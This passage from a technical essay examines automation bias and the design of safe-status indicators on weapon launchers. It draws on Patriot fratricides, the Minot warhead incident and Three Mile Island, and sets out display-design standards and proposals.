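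The rule stops applying when conditions change. If the launcher has fallen off a truck, or the radio link has dropped out since the last report, the figures from testing no longer apply. Evidence against the report can also justify a check. If the camera seems to show the barrier out of place, and such a picture is 100 times as likely with an unsafe launcher as with a safe one, the risk rises from 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 200. A check that was a waste of time a minute earlier may now be well worth making. Accepting a green light that nothing contradicts is therefore much easier to defend than explaining away a camera picture or a hot drain pipe.

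Sometimes the crew can't check whether the launcher is safe. The light is no more accurate in that case, but they can still treat the launcher as armed and stay away. Whether they should depends on how much harm staying away would do. If the only worry is electrical firing energy that drains within 60 seconds, waiting a minute does almost no harm. In combat, staying away may leave other people undefended, and the crew may have good reason to approach the launcher based on a report that nobody would accept in a training exercise.

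At Three Mile Island, the light showed only the command sent to the relief valve, not the valve's actual position. A mistake could ruin the reactor, and the crew could have closed the block valve with little trouble. Anyone who knew all this would have had strong reason to close it early in the accident. The operators had little reason to suspect the light, so the people who designed and approved the panel were in a much better position to see that it needed checking.

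## Do training, accountability and a second person make operators check?

When operators don't check a SAFE light as they should, the usual remedies are to train them, make them answer for their decisions, or add a second person. But in 2003, crews of the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft while doing largely what the Army had trained them to do.

### Two friendly aircraft in eleven engagements

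Patriot tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies each one, and fires interceptors at threats. In semi-automatic mode it fires only when an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s anti-missile system designed for nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot works in lower, more crowded airspace, where objects are easier to mistake for one another. Hawley writes that the Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode, but in the 1991 Gulf War they needed it against Iraqi ballistic missiles that arrived too fast for people to manage each step. He thinks the apparent success left the Army overconfident.

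Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The Patriot crew queried the Tornado's identification transponder, which answers coded radio signals from friendly forces, and got no reply. They fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

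The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) states that the crew had about one minute to decide. It also states that Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft if they had waited, because the Tornado's flight path was changing. But according to Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, the crew had less than 10 seconds. The two figures may refer to different parts of the engagement. If the shorter one is right, even a sceptical crew could have done little more than hesitate.

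Commanders then had batteries put their launchers on standby, so that Patriot could stay in automatic mode without firing until someone returned a launcher to ready. They apparently wanted a second look before each shot. Later in the campaign, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director, an officer at battalion level, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but the batteries below him were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor destroyed a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

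Standby had kept those launchers from firing until someone took a further step, which is close to what safing means. The tactical director either didn't know or didn't remember that only one step remained before they would fire. This error could happen even with a working status light, because someone who knew the launchers' status could still misjudge what it would take to fire them.

US Patriot units made 11 engagements in that campaign, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so 18 percent were mistaken. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, counted about 41,000 coalition sorties, which means there was only about one mistaken engagement for every 20,000 sorties. With so many friendly flights and so few enemy missiles, a system could be right about almost every aircraft and still be wrong about nearly a fifth of the targets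 its crews fired on. A crew who had learned that Patriot was hardly ever wrong would therefore have badly underestimated the chance of error when deciding whether to fire.

### What the crews could have checked

The RAF inquiry named crew training and firing doctrine as contributory factors in the loss of the Tornado, along with several others that greater vigilance would not have fixed. The criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile covered types from around the world, although the threat from Iraq's was much narrower. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew saw less of the surrounding airspace than they should have. They also lacked the codes for one of the two identification signals in use. The Defense Science Board added that the encrypted identification signal performed very poorly in the war, as it had in earlier exercises,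 and that air-defence systems shared too little information.

The crew did check by sending the identification query, and the lack of a reply seemed to confirm what was on the screen. This was weak evidence, since a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder wouldn't reply either.

The Tornado's own crew had a problem much closer to the launcher operator's. There is evidence that the navigator checked the identification switches at the right times, and the switches were set correctly, but they showed only the commanded state, not whether the system was working. The inquiry concluded that the equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure, and that some power failures gave no warning in the cockpit. The RAF had a procedure for aircraft whose identification system had failed, but a crew could follow it only if they knew about the failure. The senior officer who reviewed the inquiry recommended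 that every aircraft exchange a test signal with a control authority after take-off, and that engineers make the cockpit warning respond to every kind of failure. As the Ministry of Defence describes them, neither remedy depends on crews distrusting their switches more.

Training still mattered. The Army's board of inquiry criticised Patriot training for "rote drills", and Patriot's culture encouraged crews to react quickly and trust the system without question. Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is fully automatic in practice, whatever the rules say about human control. He complains that officials were satisfied with little more than a "warm body" at the console. Hawley is an experienced insider drawing on two accidents and many tests, but nobody has checked his conclusion by comparing trained crews with untrained ones.

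*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) adds that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was only in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement. If so, having to press a button did not make anyone examine the target. Operators could likewise come to tick a box marked "barrier confirmed" on the launcher's console without checking the barrier.

The Patriot crews were trusting the classification of a target, not a report that a weapon was safe. Like the pilots who shut down an engine over a false fire warning, they could see acting on the alarm as the cautious choice. The Patriot error rate therefore can't be applied to safing displays. But the cases suggest that crews adopt whatever attitude to a machine their employer teaches and rewards, and this would apply to a status lamp as much as to a radar screen.

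### A navy that taught its crews to doubt

The US Navy's Aegis system does much the same job from ships as Patriot, and it too can fire without human action in one of its modes. Kahn and colleagues compare how the Army used Patriot with how the Navy used Aegis. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify each contact, and they can do it by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode. The Navy warned them in a training manual that the identification equipment might not be working properly.

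In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* would have done better to believe their Aegis display. While fighting Iranian vessels, they shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis had correctly shown a civilian aircraft that was climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft that was descending.

Kahn and colleagues conclude that the Army's policies favoured the machine and the Navy's favoured people, and that each approach carries risks. The risks are well supported, but the contrast is less certain, because the Navy manual they quote dates from 1991, three years after the *Vincennes*, and can't establish what that ship's crew had learned. *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) reports that the Navy spent more than ten years after the accident rethinking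 its training, so some of the Navy's caution may have been a response to it. The manual also isn't uniformly cautious. Under its rules, sailors who are short of time and get no correct identification signal must assume that the contact is an enemy, and a crew following that rule would have fired on the Tornado.

So an employer can't use the comparison to estimate how many accidents a doubting culture prevents. It does give a reason to be careful about teaching doubt in general, because an operator who has learned only that lights can be wrong may dismiss a correct red one. She needs to know which faults the particular light she uses can miss.

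### Practising with failures

Operators could learn this by meeting the faults in training. Three experiments, all with students or other laboratory participants, tested versions of the idea.

In a flight-simulator experiment with 144 students, published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick taught some of the students specifically about automation bias and the errors it causes. Those students followed fewer wrong instructions from the automated aid, but they still missed events that it failed to announce.

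In a 2008 study, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested whether people check an automated aid more after seeing it fail. In a process-control simulation in Berlin, 24 participants used the aid to diagnose faults. All of them knew that it could be wrong, but only some saw it fail during training. Those who had seen failures looked up significantly more of the information needed to verify its advice, though still not all of it. About a fifth of the participants accepted a wrong diagnosis, and they tended to be the people who had been checking least.

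In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey found that practice with one kind of failure did not help with another. The experiment also had 24 participants, some of whom saw the aid miss real faults during training. Afterwards they monitored more carefully for missed alarms and made fewer omission errors. But they checked the aid's diagnoses no more carefully, and they accepted wrong ones as readily as people who had only been told that failures might happen.

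This suggests that launcher trainees should rehearse particular faults. Seeing the light go dark will teach them what to do about a dark light, but to learn to question a green one, they probably need to send the SAFE command in an exercise, see green, open the camera picture and find the barrier stopped halfway. In a separate exercise, the barrier should slip later, while the light stays green and the trainees are busy steering another vehicle. The Berlin experiments had only 24 people each, so the exact pattern may not hold, but rehearsing both faults takes little more work than rehearsing one.

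The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". That is compatible with these results if "prevented" means eliminated, because some of the errors became less common after training but none disappeared.

It is harder to say how long the benefit lasts. An early failure kept people checking in the second space-capsule experiment by Manzey and colleagues, but only over a matter of hours. *Misuse of automation*, by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, likewise found that failures had particularly strong effects on how people used an aid. None of these experiments brought people back a month or more later to see whether they were still checking, and a launcher crew might go years between real failures.

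### What happened when the Army changed its training

Patriot crews provide some evidence about professionals over a longer period. After 2003 the Army put incidents like the two shootdowns into its training and taught crews how to question the system's classifications. Hawley thinks accepting that Patriot can be wrong was perhaps the most important change. But he reports that similar errors kept occurring in later operational tests, especially when events departed from the script. In one test of new software, trainees completed the planned sessions without reaching the required standard, and mistaken engagements of friendly aircraft were still, in Hawley's words, "all-too-frequent".

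One reason may be that crews get used to the inserted faults. The first time an instructor inserts a false missile track, trainees have to think about it. By the fifth time it is another drill with a known response, and they are no better prepared for a fault that looks different. Hawley and colleagues, who take this point from the engineer Jens Rasmussen, recommend treating each inserted failure as one example of a class of failures. An instructor at the launcher could vary whether the linkage has snapped, the reading has frozen or the radio link has dropped. The instructor could also leave the barrier properly closed on most days, because trainees who met a fault in every exercise would learn to check only during exercises.

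Hawley and colleagues also thought Patriot crews had too little practice. An officer could qualify for a control position after about eight months, half of it on the job. An enlisted operator needed about nine months, and more than half of the formal course covered maintenance. In Israel, officers in the equivalent position had at least 31 months of training and unit experience. American air traffic controllers took between 28 and 40 months to qualify for en route work. Israeli crews also took regular practical exams, and anyone who failed one was automatically removed from alert duty.

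These figures show how seriously other organisations take similar jobs. They don't show that longer training makes people check, because Hawley and colleagues had no error rates to compare with the training times. Experience doesn't reliably make people sceptical either. Mosier's research found that more experienced airline pilots were more likely to miss problems that the automation hadn't reported. The regular examinations may be the most useful part of the Israeli arrangement for a launcher crew. An employer could use them to find out whether last year's training still affects what operators do, if the examiners occasionally included a false green light and recorded who caught it.

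Training also has limits. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for Hawley's investigation, described the Patriot operator's day as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by a minute of panic. Hawley says it is unrealistic to expect people to stay highly vigilant in these conditions. This agrees with the attentional account of complacency, since convincing an operator that her light may be wrong does not free her attention to check the camera.

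### Making people answer for their decisions

Employers often hold operators accountable because having to explain a decision seems likely to motivate an operator to take more care to get it right.

In another experiment from 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flight task. Students who were held accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer errors of omission and commission than those who were not.

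In the experiment that included the false engine-fire warning, Mosier, Skitka and Heers also varied whether the professional pilots were accountable for their performance, and found no significant difference. But pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they dealt with the automation were more likely to double-check it against other instruments, and they made fewer errors.

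The evidence is too weak to show that employers should instil a feeling of responsibility, since Mosier and colleagues found the relationship between feeling responsible and checking only after the fact and didn't assign anyone to feel accountable. Conscientious pilots may be more likely both to check their instruments and to say that they feel responsible. A more ordinary explanation for the difference between students and pilots is that the pilots were already accountable. Students taking part for course credit have nobody to answer to until an experimenter creates the obligation. Pilots already answer to an airline and a licensing authority, and would usually be aboard if the aircraft crashed, so one more demand for an explanation adds little.

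The launcher's operator is probably more like the pilot. She works under orders and knows that people may die if she is wrong, although she is kilometres from the weapon and not at risk herself. A new form reminding her that she is responsible is unlikely to change much. It might help more if her supervisor regularly asked what the camera showed before the last ten approaches, because she would then have a reason to look at it and remember. The student results weakly support this, since accountability for accuracy was one of the kinds that helped. Nobody seems to have tested it on weapon crews or found out whether people keep checking once the questions stop.

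Punishing people after an accident is even less effective. In the F/A-18 case, the Army's board recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director, saying he had enough information to stop the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair because the board was judging with hindsight and the crews had acted as their training and commanders encouraged them to. A reprimand can teach other officers to check only if they can see what the right check would have been at the time. It may also discourage operators from reporting near misses, which an employer could use to learn how often its lights are wrong.

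### Why a second person may add so little

A second person ought to help a great deal. Suppose an operator catches 80 percent of the cases where the display wrongly shows green. If an equally able colleague also checks, and each misses errors independently of the other, together they catch 96 percent.

In a flight simulator study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, pairs of students were as likely as students working alone to miss events that the automated aid didn't announce, and as likely to follow its wrong instructions. Averaged over all conditions, participants missed about 31 percent of the unannounced events. Two people who each missed 31 percent independently would both miss only about 10 percent, so the pairs got almost none of the benefit expected from a second person. The same group of researchers ran a parallel study with professional pilots and found that automation bias persisted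 in crews too, despite improved displays and explicit training to verify what the automation was doing.

Part of the explanation is that two people looking at one display see the same wrong report. They may also make less effort because they share the work, which psychologists call social loafing. Domeinski and colleagues (2007) found that people who believed a colleague was watching the same automated system checked it less than people who were on their own. In "Redundant Automation Monitoring" (2018), Dietlind Helene Cymek also found that participants monitored less when they shared the task, and that a pair's combined efforts were no better than those of one person working alone.

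A moderate drop in each operator's effort can cancel the benefit of adding a second person. In the example above, the pair catches 96 percent only if both keep up their usual effort. If each one's rate falls from 80 to 55 percent, together they catch about 80 percent, the same as a single operator. If it falls further, the pair does worse than one. This can happen even if neither is lazy, because each could sensibly spend more time on other duties, believing that the other is watching the light.

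These were laboratory studies with short sessions, and sharing a task with a stranger differs from working with someone whose life depends on you. People who have known each other for a long time might check on each other's behalf, or they might trust each other's word. We can also learn little from these experiments about two-person rules meant to stop sabotage, because the second person's job there is to watch a colleague rather than a lamp that hardly ever fails.

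An employer could divide the work so that one person reads the light and the other looks at the camera and writes down the barrier's position before hearing what the light showed. Neither could assume that the other had done the job. This division seems sensible, but it is an inference from why pairs fail, and none of these experiments tested it. Whether the camera is technically independent of the light is a separate question.

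### Five chances to notice a nuclear warhead

In August 2007 the US Air Force was moving cruise missiles from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana for retirement. Their nuclear warheads were supposed to have been replaced with dummies. A B-52 carried twelve of the missiles, six on a pylon under each wing. Despite a series of checks by different people, six of the twelve still had their nuclear warheads.

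The mistake began when planners substituted one set of missiles for another and the storage crew worked from a schedule that did not show the change. Anyone who doubted the schedule could have looked through a small window in each missile and seen what was inside. The Air Force's investigation and a 2008 review led by the retired general Larry Welch found that several people were supposed to verify the payload before the bomber left.

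| Who should have checked | What they did |
|---|---|
| Crew in the storage area | Started inspecting but did not verify every missile |
| Crew towing the missiles | Hitched up the pylon and left without verifying its payload |
| Munitions control centre | Approved the move without confirming the missiles' status in its records |
| Crew loading the bomber | Attached the pylon without identifying the warheads |
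| Radar navigator | Inspected the missiles under one wing, which were the harmless ones |

The bomber sat at Minot overnight without the guards that nuclear weapons require, flew to Barksdale the next morning, and sat there for most of the day. That evening one of the crew unloading it noticed that some of the missiles looked different, and a supervisor confirmed that they were nuclear. About 36 hours had passed since the warheads left storage.

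If five people each overlook a warhead one time in ten, all five will overlook it only once in 100,000 times, provided their errors are independent. At Minot the checks were not independent, because each crew received the missiles from people who were supposed to have inspected them already. The towing crew could assume that the storage crew had finished its work. The missiles' arrival at the bomber was itself some evidence that they were harmless, since nobody would knowingly have sent live warheads. The navigator inspected six of the twelve missiles with some care and may have taken them as a fair sample.

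This is hard to correct by urging people to check, because they have a reason not to. The previous section's calculation implies that a check is worth less when the risk is already low, and each person in a chain has reason to think that earlier checks have made it low. After four competent inspections, a fifth would add very little. But this reasoning fails if the other four people also used it to skip their inspections, because the last person is then relying only on their signatures.

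General carelessness also contributed. The Welch review described a long decline in the Air Force's attention to nuclear weapons, during which informal habits had replaced formal procedures for handing them over. Social loafing does not explain why a schedule was out of date, and a disciplined unit might well have caught the error at the first step. The reviews also cover only one failure, so they don't show how often chains of this kind had stopped a mistake.

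Minot is nevertheless the best evidence in this area, because the people involved were trained professionals handling real nuclear weapons, so bored students or low stakes can't explain the result. They were also accepting a report that a weapon was harmless, as the launcher's operator does, although theirs came on paper and by word of mouth. Adding a sixth signature would have given each of them one more colleague to rely on. An employer would learn more by finding out whether people inspect the weapons before they sign. It could occasionally put a clearly marked training warhead where the paperwork lists none, and see how many people sign for it before someone notices.

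## How should a safe indication be built and presented?

A designer can change the SAFE light itself, which training, accountability and a second person leave as it is. Engineers in several industries have written rules for doing so, often after an accident. Reviewers at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates US nuclear plants, use its *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (2020). The human engineering standard for US military equipment is MIL-STD-1472, and its latest edition is H, the Department of Defense's *Human Engineering* (2020). The rules for indicator lights below come from an older edition, the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-1472F* (1999), so a designer working today would have to compare them with H. NASA wrote similar rules for hazardous equipment on the space shuttle.

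These documents don't have the force of law. The NRC's reviewers may accept a design that departs from the guidelines, and the government is supposed to tailor the military standard to each contract. Many of the rules come from engineers' experience, without any measurement of how much they help operators. The best way to judge a rule is therefore to ask what fault it would catch at the launcher.

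### Measure the part that makes the weapon safe

After the accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC required plants to add an indication that the control panel there had lacked. *Clarification of TMI Action Plan Requirements* (1980) called for a positive indication of whether each relief and safety valve was open or closed, with an alarm. The signal could come from a reliable position detector on the valve or a reliable measurement of flow in the discharge pipe. A flow sensor would register escaping steam whatever caused the leak, including a break inside the valve that a position detector might miss.

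The launcher can't have an equivalent of the flow sensor, because the only direct way to test whether the barrier stops an explosion is to set one off. The next best thing to measure is the barrier's position. Moving the sensor from the motor shaft to the barrier allows it to detect a snapped linkage. The Department of Defense's 1999 edition includes a general rule that lights "shall display equipment response and not merely control position". A light on the motor shaft arguably obeys that rule, since the motor is equipment and it did respond, so the designer also has to ask which piece of equipment keeps people safe.

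He also has to decide how far the barrier must travel before the sensor registers it as closed. If the sensor switches too early, a barrier that has stopped partway will show as safe. If it switches only in the last fraction of a millimetre, vibration will make the light flicker on a launcher that is fine. The NRC warns that badly chosen thresholds can cause frequent false indications or hide a serious condition. The launcher's threshold should come from the explosive tests that establish where the barrier stops being reliable, with some margin added.

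NASA's *Safety Policy and Requirements for Payloads Using the Space Transportation System* (1989) required at least three independent inhibits on any payload function that could be catastrophic if operated by accident. An inhibit is a physical interruption between an energy source and the function it would set off, such as an open relay between a battery and a rocket igniter. The crew or ground controllers had to be able to monitor at least two of the inhibits, and the monitoring information had to relate as directly as possible to the monitored device.

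Monitoring each inhibit separately would have helped at Goldsboro, where a switch correctly showed "safe" on a bomb that had lost several of its other safeguards. If a launcher has both a barrier and a switch that opens the firing circuit, a single SAFE light could stay green after one of them fails. Separate readings would show the operator that only one safeguard was left, and show the maintenance crew which part to repair.

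A sensor adds wiring to a weapon, and that wiring can carry current to the wrong place. A fault in a sensor meant to show that the igniter is disconnected could help to fire it. NASA therefore required designers to limit the current in monitoring circuits, or otherwise make sure that a credible fault in them could not trigger the hazardous function.

### Keep the order and the reading apart

When the operator presses the SAFE button, she needs to know that the console has registered the press. A few seconds later, she needs to know what the barrier did. A single green light isn't enough for both, because she can't tell which one it indicates.

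The NRC distinguishes "demand" information, which shows the state someone has commanded, from status information, which shows the state in effect. Displays should identify which they show. This guideline comes from the NRC's 1981 edition, published two years after Three Mile Island. Under another guideline, changes in a display should have a one-to-one relation with the plant states they represent, because a display with more than one interpretation is easy to misunderstand. The lamp that lights on command does not meet this guideline, since it looks the same whether the barrier has closed or jammed.

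The NRC's term "actual status" slightly overstates what the display shows. The control room receives the sensed state, which matches the actual state only while the sensor and everything after it are working. A label such as BARRIER SENSOR: CLOSED is more accurate than SAFE and reminds the operator which part the sensor covers.

The military colour code gives designers a simple way to distinguish an order to make the launcher safe from confirmation that it is safe. In the Department of Defense's 1999 edition, green means that a condition is satisfactory and "it is all right to proceed". White is for conditions that are neither right nor wrong, including an action in progress, provided the light doesn't imply that the action has succeeded. The order fits this definition of white exactly. If the console turns green when someone presses the button, it signals permission to proceed before anything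 has happened.

Edition H covers feedback in its section on information systems, which Astro UXDS's *MIL-STD-1472 Compliance* (2022) reproduces in an audit of Astro, a set of ready-made screen components for space software. The section requires every input to produce a response that the user can perceive. When a process finishes or aborts, the system must indicate the outcome. If the computer will take more than a second to respond, it must show that it is processing. Together, these clauses require the system to acknowledge a command and later report the result, though a designer could still make the two easy to confuse.

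The Astro team judged its components compliant with all three clauses. For many other clauses, it noted that compliance is the responsibility of the developer who builds an application from the components. A developer could connect a compliant green symbol to the SAFE button, and the symbol would still pass an audit.

The two messages should appear next to each other. The NRC recommends close spacing for information people have to compare, and an operator is more likely to notice that SAFE ORDERED and BARRIER OPEN don't match if they appear on the same line.

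### Make "safe" depend on a signal

If a dark lamp means safe, a burnt-out bulb, a blown fuse or a dead computer can produce a false safe indication. Requiring a positive signal for safe prevents this, because such a fault then removes the indication.

The Department of Defense's 1999 edition forbids designers to use the absence of a signal to indicate "ready" or "in tolerance" unless the operator can easily test the lamp and its circuit and doesn't need to notice the change quickly. The same clause forbids using the absence of a signal to indicate a malfunction. Under these two rules, a dark indicator can mean little except that something is wrong with the indicator or its power. This is consistent with another clause, which requires a display failure to be immediately apparent.

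The 1999 edition also says that incandescent indicators need two lamps or two filaments, so that when one burns out the light dims noticeably but remains usable. A panel of these indicators needs a control that tests all the lights at once, and the test should be able to cover the whole indicator circuit as well as the bulbs. Sunlight or a reflection must not make an unlit indicator look lit. Otherwise, low sun on a vehicle's dashboard could make a green SAFE lamp give a false indication, just as a short circuit could.

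The wiring should also be designed so that a fault does not falsely indicate that the weapon is safe. Suppose a switch at the barrier closes when the barrier is in place and completes the circuit for the green light. A cut wire will turn the light off, which errs on the side of caution. But if the insulation wears through and the two wires touch, the current will bypass the switch and the green light will stay on even when the barrier is not in place.

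Burglar alarms commonly guard against this with resistors, and the launcher could too. Put one 1,000-ohm resistor permanently in the loop at the barrier end. Put a second in series with it, and let the barrier's switch bypass the second one when the barrier is closed. The controller then measures the resistance of the loop:

- about 1,000 ohms: barrier closed
- about 2,000 ohms: barrier not closed
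- close to zero: the wires are touching
- extremely high: a wire has broken

Only the first reading can produce a green light. The method lets the console detect two common wiring faults, but it would miss a short across the switch itself or welded switch contacts, because either would still give 1,000 ohms.

NASA's payload rules stated that an indicator should change state if its monitor fails or loses input. This goes further than the clause in *MIL-STD-1901A* that bans false non-armed indications. That clause lets an indicator keep showing "armed" after its monitor fails, but under NASA's rule the indicator should change so that the crew learns about the fault.

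### Date the reading and admit when there isn't one

A console that keeps showing the last message it received will look normal after the radio link drops. The NRC recommends adding the time to any information whose age matters to the task. Edition H requires a label whenever a user freezes a display, according to the text reproduced by Astro UXDS. An operator whose screen freezes because of a fault needs that label more, but the fault may also have stopped the software that would draw it.

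The controller should timestamp each reading when it takes the measurement, and the console should compare that time with its own clock. If the console instead stamps each message on arrival, a launcher computer that has crashed in a loop and keeps sending the same old reading will appear up to date. Comparing times won't detect a stuck contact, which produces fresh, correctly dated readings that are wrong.

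Few operators will calculate a reading's age each time they glance at a lamp, so the console should turn off the green light once the reading is too old. The designer has to choose that age limit, for example for a launcher that reports once a second over a link that loses 1 percent of messages at random.

| Console withdraws green after | Unnecessary withdrawals per launcher |
|---|---|
| 1 missed message | about 860 a day |
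| 2 in a row | about 9 a day |
| 3 in a row | about 1 every 12 days |

Waiting for three missed messages instead of reacting to the first adds only about two seconds and prevents nearly all the false withdrawals. Real radio links lose messages in bursts, for example when a vehicle drives behind a hill, so the actual figures would be worse and the designer would have to measure them. For a crew that will take several minutes to reach the launcher, a limit of ten seconds might work just as well.

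The console should show UNKNOWN when the reading is too old or the loop resistance makes no sense. On a display with only SAFE and ARMED, either word would be a guess. Showing SAFE risks a false safe indication. ARMED is more cautious, but it would then cover both broken radios and live weapons, and after enough broken radios the crew will start to discount it. UNKNOWN is accurate, and from it the operator can see that the problem is a missing reading and start looking for the fault, as the missile crews at F.E. Warren did.

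The crew should treat UNKNOWN the same way as ARMED and stay away. An operator may still want the last reading, because "closed eight seconds ago" and "closed yesterday" call for different next steps. The console can show that reading and its age in small grey text, well away from anything green.

### Alarm when the order and the reading disagree

If the order and the reading are displayed separately, the operator still has to compare them. The experiments on complacency suggest that she often won't while she is steering another vehicle. A computer can compare them continuously. The console should sound an alarm if the operator has ordered SAFE and the sensor still shows the barrier open after it has had time to close, or if the barrier closes and later slips.

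The alarm has to allow time for the barrier to move and the radio messages to arrive. If the barrier takes two seconds to move and the radio messages take another second, an alarm without a delay would sound after every command, and operators would learn to silence it. A five-second limit would allow for those three seconds. Until the limit is reached, the white light can show that the action is still in progress.

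Comparing the order with the reading also helps to find faulty sensors. Suppose the barrier's contact has welded shut, and the sensor always reads "closed". Nothing looks wrong while the launcher is safed. The next time the operator orders it to arm, the reading will still be "closed", and the console can report the disagreement. The crew then learns about the bad sensor before it has to rely on the next green light. But the comparison catches this fault only when somebody arms the launcher, so a welded contact could go unnoticed for two years if the launcher stays safed that long. A unit could shorten that period by regularly moving the barrier with the explosives removed.

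An ordinary SAFE light shouldn't compete for attention. The Department of Defense's *Human Engineering Design Criteria for Military Systems, Equipment and Facilities*, an older edition of the standard, classes a signal that indicates a safe or normal configuration as an advisory signal. The 1999 edition ranks informational signals last, after emergency action, critical warnings, warnings and cautions. A disagreement after a SAFE order should rank much higher, because someone may already be walking towards the launcher. Flashing red suits this signal because the 1999 edition reserves it for emergencies that need immediate action or for averting injury or damage. If the flashing mechanism fails, the light must stay on steadily.

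### The launcher's light, redesigned

Together, these rules replace the green SAFE light with a small panel. The sensor is on the barrier, the controller timestamps each reading, and a five-second limit applies to movement.

| Order | Latest reading | What the panel shows | What the crew does |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE, under 5 seconds ago | Open | White: SAFE ORDERED, MOVING | Waits |
| SAFE | Closed and recent | Green: BARRIER CLOSED, with the time | Follows the approach rule |
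| SAFE, over 5 seconds ago | Open | Flashing red and a tone: BARRIER OPEN | Stays away |
| ARM | Open | Steady red: ARMED | Stays away |
| ARM, over 5 seconds ago | Closed | Yellow: ORDER AND SENSOR DISAGREE | Stays away, tests the sensor |
| Either | Too old or invalid | Yellow: UNKNOWN, with the last reading in grey | Stays away, restores the reading |
| Either | Any | Dark: the panel has failed | Stays away, repairs the panel |

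The crew is told to stay away in five of the seven rows and to wait in one. The panel shows green only with the right order, the right reading and a recent time, so most single faults will take it out of the green row. A fault can cause a false green only if it produces the same reading as a closed barrier, as the welded contact does.

Steady red for an armed launcher departs from the 1999 colour code, in which red means that something has failed or that a mission can't succeed without corrective action. A deliberately armed launcher is working as intended, so yellow, for caution, would fit the code better. But if the crew's other weapon consoles use red for armed, a yellow one could cause a mistake, and the NRC advises following conventions that users already know. Consistency across the crew's equipment probably matters more here than the choice of colour. Words on the indicator also help.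 The 1999 edition gives preference to lights with a legend over plain coloured lamps, and edition H, as reproduced by Astro UXDS, requires a second form of coding where colour-blind users couldn't tell the colours apart.

The panel can show only what somebody thought to measure, so it wouldn't reveal a crack in a barrier that was in the correct position. Similarly, the *Estonia*'s panel showed the pins but not the strength of the bow.

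### Should the display show how sure it is?

A green light looks the same on a dry day, when the barrier rarely fails, as on an icy day, when it fails often. A display could also show the operator how reliable each report is.

In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information* (2006), John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter tested whether showing pilots an automated aid's confidence helps them use it. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with an aid that helped them detect and deal with ice on the aircraft. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall. The other 15 also saw a continually updated indication of the aid's confidence in its current advice. Those 15 pilots had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing, were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working,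 and estimated the aid's accuracy better.

The participants were experienced professionals and they did better at the task, which is stronger evidence than a finding about what people say they trust. The improvement depended on the aid being able to estimate, at least roughly, when it was likely to be wrong. The original SAFE light can't do this because its sensor is on the motor shaft. When the linkage snaps, the shaft reading stays clean, so a confidence indicator based on signal quality would show high confidence in a false report.

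The launcher could take account of known risky conditions, such as ice, a recent fall or an overdue test, but percentages would be a poor way to show the result. The risk that a launcher with a green light is unsafe is about 1 in 20,000 in ordinary weather and 1 in 380 in ice. Expressed as confidence that the launcher is safe, these figures become 99.995 percent and 99.7 percent, which both look like near certainty. A message such as ICE: INSPECT BEFORE APPROACH would be more useful because it gives the crew the action that the figures justify.

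Graded alarms apply the same idea to danger signals. An ordinary alarm is either on or off, while a graded one distinguishes strong evidence of a problem from weak evidence. Rebecca Wiczorek and Dietrich Manzey compared the two in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (2014). Participants responded to alerts while doing another task, and some could check the alerts against the raw data. With graded alarms, people trusted the system more, followed its alerts more often, and did better at both tasks. Being able to check the raw data improved responses to alerts with either kind of alarm, but checking made people worse at their other task only when they had the ordinary alarm.

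The launcher's operator has the same difficulty of dividing her attention, so the finding is relevant to her. It supports grading the warnings and giving her a camera picture to check them against. Grading can also go wrong. Take the earlier example of a display that catches 99 of 100 unsafe launchers but also gives 999 false warnings, so that only 9 percent of its warnings are right. Now divide the warnings into two grades:

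| Grade | True warnings | False warnings | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flashing red | 90 | 50 | 64% |
| Yellow | 9 | 949 | about 1% |

The red warning is now much more believable. But if crews come to treat yellow as harmless, they will approach nine unsafe launchers that an ungraded red light might have kept them away from, as well as the one the display missed. The launcher is unsafe about once in every 100 yellow lights, compared with once in every 99,000 green ones. Grading therefore works for the launcher only if crews stay away on both red and yellow, and use the difference to decide how urgently to respond.

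For the same reason, the safe indication should not show degrees of confidence. A hurried crew would be tempted to treat a pale green for "probably closed" as green. If the evidence for a closed barrier is weak, the panel should show UNKNOWN.

### What the extra states cost

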